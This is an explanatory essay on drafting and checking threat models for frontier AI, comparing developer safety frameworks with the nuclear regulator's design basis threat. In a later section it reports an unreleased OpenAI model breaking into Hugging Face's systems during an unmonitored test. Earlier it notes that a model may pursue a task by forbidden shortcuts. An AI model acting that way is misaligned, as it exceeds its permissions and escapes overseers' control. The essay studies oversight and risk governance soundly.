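# Who should write and verify threat models for frontier AI, and how classified intelligence reaches them

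## What a threat model for AI contains, and who does what in making one

A threat model for an AI system is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which route, with what help from the system, and how badly. Computer security engineers were writing threat models long before AI companies were. In AI, they usually cover a frontier model, where "model" means a trained program and "frontier" means it is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. Developers use threat models to choose what to test before a release and which safeguards to build. Governments use them to decide which systems need their attention.

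A threat model draws on knowledge held by different organizations. The developer knows what its system can do. Intelligence agencies sometimes know what hostile groups and states want and what has held them back so far, but they keep most of that secret.

### The parts of a threat model

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), provides an official template. A developer that follows the draft lists "threat profiles" before it trains a model. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the resulting harm. Dividing these more finely gives seven parts: the actor, its aim, its resources, its route, what the AI system adds, the obstacle that the system removes,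 and the harm.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or ungrounded. It proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would specify these before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This matters because developers learn little about what a novice could do with a model by testing it with trained biologists. One ability may also need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

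An attacker's aim matters because it determines how far they will go. A group that wants a ransom has reason to leave its victim able to pay, while a group that wants disruption doesn't have that reason to limit the damage.

The route is the series of tasks that leads to harm, and an AI model usually helps with only some of them. Many harms also need physical equipment, materials or means of distribution. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that existing controls on those materials may matter more than anything the model can do.

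The system's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond that of the tools the attacker already has. For cyberattacks, the institute suggests looking for "bottlenecks", the steps that currently limit a given group. A model could ease a bottleneck by letting the same people attempt more attacks (automation), raising the success rate of each attempt (attainment), or enabling people who could not have attempted the attack before (accessibility).

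The draft includes a simple calculation of the marginal risk from automation. If a model takes over work that fills 20% of the time an operation needs, each attack takes 0.8 of the former time, so the group can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attempts, the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. The institute warns that the real relation is unlikely to be linear, because the next target may be harder than the last, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes.

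The calculation for automation also assumes that the attacker was short of time. If the group instead lacked someone to launder the proceeds, saving a fifth of its working hours would change very little, which is why the obstacle gets a separate line.

### Threat assessments, evaluations, thresholds and safety cases

Several other documents and tests are related to threat models, and people often use their names loosely. A threat assessment is a judgement, usually by an intelligence agency, of what real adversaries intend to do and can do. It doesn't have to mention AI. A model evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government treats a model as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

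Suppose an agency's threat assessment is that certain gangs want to extort money from water companies. The threat model links that assessment to a particular AI system by setting out which steps the gangs find hard and which of those the system could do for them. Evaluators then test the system on those steps, and a score above a set threshold triggers extra safeguards. The safety case is the argument that the remaining danger is acceptable with those safeguards in place.

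A mistake in the threat model carries through to the evaluations and the safety case. If it describes the wrong attacker, the evaluators test the wrong skill, and the safety case can be logical and still worthless. Zhang gives an example of why the description of the actor matters. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The same uncertainty about lone amateurs would have been a different finding and would have called for different safeguards. Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that month that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety.

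### Misuse, theft and the model's own behaviour

The template above covers misuse, in which somebody uses a model to harm others. A model can also be the target. A thief may copy its weights (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run the model elsewhere), or a saboteur may tamper with its training. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) classes misuse as "effect on world" and attacks on the model as "effect on model". Theft can lead to misuse, since the developer's monitoring doesn't cover a stolen copy.

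Misuse and theft of a model need separate threat models, because the people involved may differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a developer's reasoning on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer expected actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from its model, but thought they were unlikely to be able to steal it. For a model strong at cyberattacks, it expected interest from well-resourced states. A security team that planned only for the actors in the weapons scenario would badly underestimate who might try to steal a model.

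Harmful behaviour by the model itself fits the usual template poorly. Ee and colleagues list the exclusive focus on adversaries as a limitation of the threat-based approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, raised a similar point about the first draft of the American guidelines. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for further guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a system pursues ends its makers did not intend.

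When there is no outside attacker, the threat model lists the AI system itself as the actor. Its resources are the tools, permissions and network access people have given it, and its "aim" may be just to finish a task by a forbidden shortcut. Intelligence agencies probably have little to contribute here, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own tests and logs.

### Drafting, supplying, checking and deciding

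Making and using a threat model involves four jobs. Somebody drafts it, somebody supplies intelligence about real adversaries, somebody who did not write it checks it, and somebody uses it to decide whether to release the AI model, restrict it or hold it back.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives most of this work to the developer, which writes the profiles, tests the model and decides whether to deploy it. Outside evaluators and auditors complement the developer's work, and government agencies study sensitive risks "in classified settings". But the institute acknowledges that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that a developer may have no access to the people who understand it. In nuclear security, by contrast, the state describes the attacker in a "design basis threat", which the plant's operator must be able to withstand.

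A recent American order comes close to giving all four jobs to one agency. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the Director of the NSA then makes the final decision on whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". So the NSA helps to develop the process, is a main source of the intelligence behind it, and applies it. Hickok also finds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

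Suppose that NSA analysts overestimate how much one skill would help a foreign state and build that error into the benchmark, which their own Director then uses to rule on models. A developer without clearance cannot see the assumption and so cannot dispute it. If the analysts instead overlooked a skill, the error would be even harder to notice, because the benchmark would not flag any model for it. The agency also has its own interests, since it collects intelligence from foreign networks and a model that finds software flaws is useful for that work.

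Hickok's article is an opinion piece, and the order is less extreme than a pure case would be, because three bodies share the drafting and developers take part voluntarily. Secrecy is also reasonable, as Hickok acknowledges, because an adversary who could read the benchmark might work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. That justifies keeping the benchmark from the public, but not from a reviewer outside the NSA who holds the necessary clearance.

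A developer that does all four jobs is in no better position, because it has to guess at the adversary, checks its own work, and has a product to sell.

### How classification works

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret and may lawfully show only to authorised people. The main American rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order sets three levels according to the damage that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, or weapons of mass destruction.

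A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Executive Order 13526 generally also requires the person to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means needing a particular secret for a particular task. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on biological risks has no automatic right to read classified reports about foreign hackers.

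The order also requires anyone who summarises a classified report to carry its markings over into the new document, so any part of a threat model that paraphrases a Secret assessment becomes Secret too. A threat model is almost by definition a compilation, and officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. But the order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or commissions, so a developer that works alone from public sources would normally fall outside it.

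Classification decisions leave plenty of room for judgement. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), describes the State Department approving a document for release and the CIA overruling it. She also reports that the most recent usable count, from 2017, was 58,501 original decisions to classify something and 49 million "derivative" ones, in which people reused material that was already secret.

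Under the White House order, a leak does not declassify information, so a fact can be widely reported and still be classified. The reasoning is that an adversary has to allow for a press report being wrong, and official confirmation removes that doubt. Confirmation may also reveal how the state learned the fact, or break a promise to a foreign partner.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted evidence from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret site in Poland. The site's location was already widely known, as two dissenting justices stressed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The majority still found that official confirmation could harm national security, partly because foreign intelligence services might stop trusting the CIA to keep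 its promises. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Stephen Breyer added that confirmation from the contractors would be "tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself".

The case concerned evidence in court and contractors who were central to the events, but it suggests a difficulty for AI developers. If a company works closely with an intelligence agency and then publishes a threat model that names a particular group, readers may take the name as the agency's confirmation, even if the company got it from a newspaper.

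### A worked example: an attack on a water utility

In the example below, a criminal group uses an AI model to attack a regional water utility. The group and the utility are invented, and all figures are illustrative.

| Part | Entry (all figures illustrative) | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group of six people, working from abroad | Public sources for the type of group; only an intelligence agency for a particular group with current plans |
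| Aim | A ransom of $2 million | Public sources for past demands; only an intelligence agency for present intentions |
| Resources | $150,000, three months, no experience with water-treatment equipment | Public sources for a rough estimate; only an intelligence agency for this group |
| Route | From the utility's office network towards the systems that control its pumps | Public sources in outline; the utility knows its own weak points |
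| What the AI system adds | Takes over work that filled 20% of the group's time; explains unfamiliar equipment | The developer, from tests and usage records |
| Obstacle removed | Shortage of working time, or of specialist knowledge | The developer knows what the system can do; only an intelligence agency is likely to know what held this group back |
| Harm | Ten days without billing and, at worst, two days without water for 300,000 people; $40 million in all | Public sources, with help from the utility |

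Suppose the group had a 2% chance each year of succeeding against this utility. If time was the group's obstacle, the earlier calculation applies and the chance rises by a quarter, to 2.5%. The extra 0.5 percentage points, multiplied by $40 million, gives an added expected loss of $200,000 a year.

Now suppose instead that the obstacle was knowledge of the equipment, and that ten other groups had stayed away for the same reason. If each of them now has a 2.5% chance, they add an expected $10 million a year, fifty times as much. The AI system and its test results are the same in both versions. The versions differ in what had kept the criminals away, which no developer can find out by testing its model.

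A real attack gives some idea of how much public evidence can reveal. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a January 2026 intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models and got into the utility's office network. Claude then identified a system close to the industrial controls as a promising target, but the attempt to enter it failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the controls.

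This is good evidence of what the AI added. Dragos saw no new techniques, but tools that would traditionally have taken days or weeks were ready within hours, and the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment until Claude supplied it. This suggests that the AI contributed both automation and accessibility. Dragos sells security, but its finding that the AI brought no novel ability against industrial systems does little to help it sell more.

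Almost nothing is known about the actor. Dragos could not identify the intruder and found no overlap with any group it tracks. The intruder might have been a gang, a state, or one person with two subscriptions, and each would need a different threat model.

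## Threat models written by the developer

Leading AI developers write their own threat models and explain how in published safety frameworks. These documents list the dangers a company tests for and describe what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. The main ones include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies choose the dangers, gather evidence, trace a route to harm, set a threshold and design a test for it, in roughly that order.

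### Choosing the dangers

Threat modelling typically begins with the worst outcomes, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers can look for these in past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. They also have to decide which attackers to consider, from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, skilled and well-funded teams that often work for a state.

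OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The AI must have a plausible path to causing the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

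The measurability requirement keeps a danger off the main list if nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers into "Research Categories", which it promises to study further.

The three companies end up with different lists:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Covered |
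| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds | Covered |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No threshold | Left out in 2025 | Covered |
| A model that acts against its developer's wishes | One threshold | Several Research Categories | Covered |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Covered |

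It is surprising that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, since the intruder at the Monterrey water utility used an Anthropic model. But Anthropic treats its list as a minimum, and it can add cyberattacks in its Risk Report. It publishes this report every three to six months and must set out in it its threat models and how it chose them.

### Gathering the evidence

OpenAI says its risk assessment "draws on our own internal research and signals" and, where appropriate, adds feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the U.S. government. Google DeepMind lists "internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant external research", and may also involve governments where appropriate. At Anthropic, "internal subject matter experts" draft the Risk Report, then collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. Government information therefore reaches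 these threat models only if the developer asks for it and an agency agrees to share it.

Developers can also commission studies. When automated tests leave OpenAI unsure, it can order a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, adds commissioned research reports as a possible source. A laboratory study can show whether people with little training get further with the model than without it, but not how many real groups would try.

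A developer's records of misuse are the closest thing it has to its own intelligence. OpenAI calls past deployments "an important source of information about existing risks". The company learns of incidents from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. An analyst reading its logs may be able to see what somebody was trying to do, where they got stuck and whether the model got them past that point. That is direct evidence of the obstacle the AI removed, otherwise the hardest part of a threat model for a developer to fill in.

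These records cover only people the company noticed misusing its own service, so they miss anyone using a stolen copy of the model. The Monterrey intruder used models from two companies, so neither company's logs would show the whole attack. A rise in recorded misuse may just mean that the company has become better at spotting it. And as OpenAI acknowledges, developers may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized", for which no records exist.

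### From a route to a threshold and a test

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about Anthropic's latest rewrite of its policy, says one early hope for these policies was that they would increase efforts "to tie capabilities to threat models". Google DeepMind explains that link most clearly. It identifies "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, then sets its threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm.

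A cyberattack may require someone to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and hide from the defenders. If the developer's threshold requires a model to do all three, a model that can do only the first two falls below it. But that threshold is too high if the attackers already have someone who is good at hiding, because they need only the other two abilities from the model. The developer could find this out only by knowing something about the attackers.

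OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the attacker in their thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns a similar person, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree. Its higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Anthropic says it has focused on teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors", but cites no source for that judgement.

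OpenAI wants its evaluations to "approximate the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Its evaluators therefore use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software. If the company plans to release the weights, they should also try retraining the model, as an attacker could. For biological weapons, they test five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

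Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model becomes critically dangerous. Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive.

Developers mostly approve their threat models internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, "reviews and approves these threat models". Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must obtain an outside review only in limited circumstances, for example if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, requests one.

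### What the law requires developers to write

Twelve companies published frameworks voluntarily after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and legislators have since begun to require them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risks, including those from models that they use only internally. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the penalty depends on what they have promised, developers have a reason to promise little or write vaguely. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also rely on frameworks that developers write.

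The European Union comes closer to requiring a threat model. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and they can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework, develop scenarios of how systemic risks could arise, and model those risks.

OpenAI says in its compliance document that it has processes "to develop risk scenarios and threat models" and that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It draws on literature reviews, market analyses, experts and the monitoring of earlier models. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

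These laws seem to have changed what OpenAI covers. The company left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, yet its compliance document includes harmful manipulation. The compliance document also sets a far lower bar for harm than the framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. But when OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

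### How outside researchers graded the frameworks

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They graded every company on every criterion and supported the grades with quotations and reasons.

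Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%. Risk modelling, the part closest to threat modelling, counted towards the grade for risk identification. The median grade for risk identification was 16%, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored 47%.

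Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so they could easily miss a danger outside the usual categories. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without that definition an outsider cannot tell whether a threshold is set correctly. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most left themselves discretion with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

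The study graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Its criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study, so the scores partly measure agreement with one group's view of good practice. The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss because, whatever one thinks of the criteria, each company had left out commitments that a competitor had already made.

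Some of the grades are now out of date. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the earlier versions as 2.2 for Anthropic, 2 for OpenAI and 3.0 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. The new policy introduced the Risk Reports and their explicit threat models, but it also dropped Anthropic's commitment to safeguards that would keep risk acceptable whatever its competitors did.

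Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, adding lower thresholds for dangers that are significant but not critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges it an improvement but finds that it still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before training continues.

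### The case for the developer as author

Supporters of leaving the threat model to the developer argue that the developer knows the system best, can revise the document fastest, and bears responsibility for the harm its product does. Critics reply that the developer also has a product to sell and knows little about the people who might misuse it.

The developer has the best access to the system, and outsiders need its permission to test an unreleased model or read the model's logs. But the developer can still misjudge what it has built. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

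The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. A company that must pay for this extra computing when a model is dangerous has an incentive to conclude that the model is not dangerous. Pachocki's account describes a mistake rather than a cover-up, and an outsider with less access might well have made the same one. OpenAI has also reached conclusions against its own interest. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra, and the company paused work on the model.

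Developers' ignorance of adversaries is a more serious problem for the first premise. In the water-utility example, the added risk differed fiftyfold between two versions with identical test results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, asked the company to say which threats and actors it planned to withstand. Anthropic does tie its recommended security for some models to the "strongest and most plausible threat actors", but identifying those actors is intelligence work.

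This objection is weaker when the company holds most of the evidence about a danger, such as harmful behaviour by the model itself. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automated AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. A developer can also recruit novices and watch what they can do with a model, but it has no comparable way to study a foreign state's weapons programme.

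Good evidence supports the second premise, speed. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August 2026, within days of the relevant tests, and published it the next day. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July. But developers don't always act this quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level and linked to the company's announcement of the 2025 version.

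A developer can weaken its threat model as quickly as it can strengthen it. The SaferAI researchers found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes and publishes a log of them, which lets outsiders see when a commitment has been weakened but doesn't prevent it. A developer could also rewrite its threat model every week without learning what an agency knows about a particular group.

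A company that profits from a risky product should be responsible for foreseeing the harm. If it writes the threat model itself, it also can't blame someone else for missing a threat. But the company bears the cost of caution, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic describes a related problem in which one developer pauses, others continue, and those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to remain more protective than that competitor and to disclose the change publicly.

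The people who draft threat models also depend on the company for their jobs. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. Even if the report is wrong, the managers who decide when to release a product can also reorganise the team that assesses it. Anthropic itself thinks the best arrangement is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties". Under its proposal, developers would still write the risk analyses, but someone else would decide whether they were good enough.

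A developer is also responsible only for dangers it could have known about. If a government knew of an attacker and kept that secret, it would be unfair to blame the company for leaving the attacker out of its threat model, though the company could still be asked whether it had tried to find out. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", and plans to consult the U.S. government on what safeguards it needs.

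## Threat models set by the state in nuclear security

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, wrote the first design basis threat for them in the late 1970s. It describes possible attackers, and each plant's owner has to show that the plant's guards, barriers and alarms could stop them. The design basis threat is the fullest working example of a threat model that a government writes and private companies must act on.

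The design basis threat is the worst attack that the NRC thinks a private company should have to withstand, rather than the worst that could happen. The government is responsible for dealing with an "enemy of the United States", so plants need not defend themselves against one. This exemption dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida.

### How the NRC writes the threat and tests the plants

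The best public account of the process is the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), which reviews how the NRC rewrote its design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC relies on other agencies to gather intelligence. Its threat assessment staff read those agencies' reports and secure databases, and normally report to the five commissioners twice a year. They find very little about nuclear plants in particular, so they mostly study attacks elsewhere and judge whether somebody could repeat them at an American reactor.

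When screening capabilities, the staff first discard any that are already in the design basis threat, or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they look at who has used the capability, where, how often and against what kind of target. They distinguish weapons used in a civil war from weapons used in a stable country, because attackers would find it harder to stay hidden and move equipment in the United States than in a war zone. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells and rejected a higher number, partly because a bigger group is easier to catch. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict this choice, but stressed how uncertain it was.

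The commissioners then decide by majority vote. The public regulations describe the attackers in general terms, and licensees (the companies licensed to run plants) receive the details separately. As NRC (2007) explains, each licensee plans a defence against this threat to suit its own site. One plant that GAO visited had boulders weighing up to seven tons around it, while another used its open land to keep vehicles far from its buildings. The NRC must approve each plan.

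Finally, the NRC tests the plan with mock attacks, which it calls "force-on-force" inspections. In the inspections GAO observed, a trained team usually attacked a plant three times over three days, using laser equipment in place of live weapons. The attackers tried to reach a "target set", the smallest collection of equipment they would have to disable to cause a release of radiation. They could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat.

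At one site, attackers reached their targets in two of the three mock attacks, though it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. The NRC concluded that it could not validate the plant's defence. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and passed a second inspection. During the first inspection, some guards had left their outer posts once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat allowed. The rules could be read to permit this, but a real group might have been larger.

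### What is secret, and who can read it

The general description is public in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. The attackers have military training, are "willing to kill or be killed", and may split into several groups. An employee may help them, either by passing on information or by joining in the violence. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. The description also covers bombs in vehicles or boats, and cyberattacks.

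The public text does not give the number of attackers, the size of a bomb or a full list of weapons. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), these details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which contain both classified information and "safeguards information". Safeguards information is a separate category of sensitive but unclassified detail about how plants protect themselves. The NRC sent the detailed threat of 2003 to licensees as safeguards information.

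An employee can read safeguards information without a security clearance. The NRC's rules generally require a need to know, an FBI criminal-records check and a background check that shows the person is trustworthy. A guard can therefore learn how many attackers to expect without seeing the intelligence behind the number. AI developers could use a similar arrangement, since most of their security engineers need to know what to defend against but not how an agency learned of the threat.

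The disadvantage is that outsiders have little information to judge by. GAO noted that secrecy made it hard for the NRC to calm public fears about security. GAO's own staff could read the details but could not discuss them with the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group they interviewed.

Britain's counterpart to the design basis threat is a secret document called the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions, which operators use to plan their security. The Office for Nuclear Regulation then approves their plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises governments on nuclear security, recommends that a state first assess the threats to the whole country and then decide which of them operators must protect against. For less dangerous sites, its guidance allows a simpler threat statement. Separating the assessment from the decision makes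 it easier to see whether officials have left out an attacker because he is unlikely or because he is expensive to stop, a distinction the NRC blurred in 2003.

### How the industry's objections changed the 2003 threat

The NRC's staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state governments in January 2003. They kept analysing intelligence while they collected comments, and sent their final recommendations to the commissioners in April. GAO compared the draft, the recommendations and the version the commissioners approved. It also read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four who took part.

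| Part of the threat | Objection from the industry's trade body | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely at that size, and some sites lacked the land for barriers | Reduced to the size the industry had proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would make existing shielding obsolete; another would cost up to $7 million a site to defend against, then up to $2 million a year | Removed several, kept others | Removed two more |
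| Violent insider | Up to $8 million a site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |

The changes to the vehicle bomb look the most suspicious, because the staff settled on exactly the size the industry wanted. They argued that terrorists had rarely used anything as large as the bomb in the draft, but also that including it would not be "reasonable or practical", which has nothing to do with what terrorists can do. Still, the smaller bomb was bigger than most bombs terrorists had used, so it may have been a sensible choice even if the staff reached it in the wrong way.

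The commissioners' decision on weapons is harder to defend. They removed two weapons that the staff had good evidence for including. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The document recording the decision contained no reason for removing them. In the written votes, one commissioner classed the weapons as those of an enemy of the United States, and another asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope with them. A third wanted to keep both, and told GAO that he thought defending against one of them was affordable.

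The Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites, drew on similar intelligence about the number of attackers and vehicle bombs, but its design basis threat included several weapons that the NRC's did not. Intelligence alone is evidently not enough to decide what belongs in a threat model, because somebody also has to decide how much protection is worth paying for.

GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined" and accepted that commissioners may consider what a private company can reasonably do. But it found that the process created the appearance that the NRC had based changes on what the industry was willing to defend against. It also noted that the staff had adopted changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". NRC officials replied that the staff had analysed the same intelligence further and considered whether the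 defences were reasonable. Both accounts may be true. Analysts who interpret ambiguous intelligence while hearing what each interpretation would cost may not know whether the intelligence or the cost changed their minds.

*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* described the findings as evidence of "inappropriate influence", although GAO had only raised that possibility.

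GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what is unreasonable to ask of private guards. Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, replied that the Commission "rejects any implication of arbitrariness". He argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the Commission's judgement and that the voting record explained its decisions well enough. He added that the NRC had collected comments during the analysis to save time after September 11, and had since returned to finishing its proposals before seeking comments.

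GAO later marked its recommendations as implemented. The NRC had assigned the evaluation of outside comments to other branches, which addresses the first problem fairly well. For the second, GAO cited a 2007 rule that limited the "enemy of the United States" exemption to attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The rule is clearer than what came before, but it doesn't specify how much weight the commissioners should give to cost.

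### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules and "reduce unnecessary burdens". The public description of the attackers was still in force in July 2026, but how plants prepare for those attackers and who tests the plants have changed or may soon change.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop running mock attacks by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each plant will then run its own exercise while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the target, but the plant will help plan the attack. The NRC will also stop labelling the results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that the attacks will be more realistic because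 plants know their own buildings best, and that both sides will learn more if they aren't trying to win.

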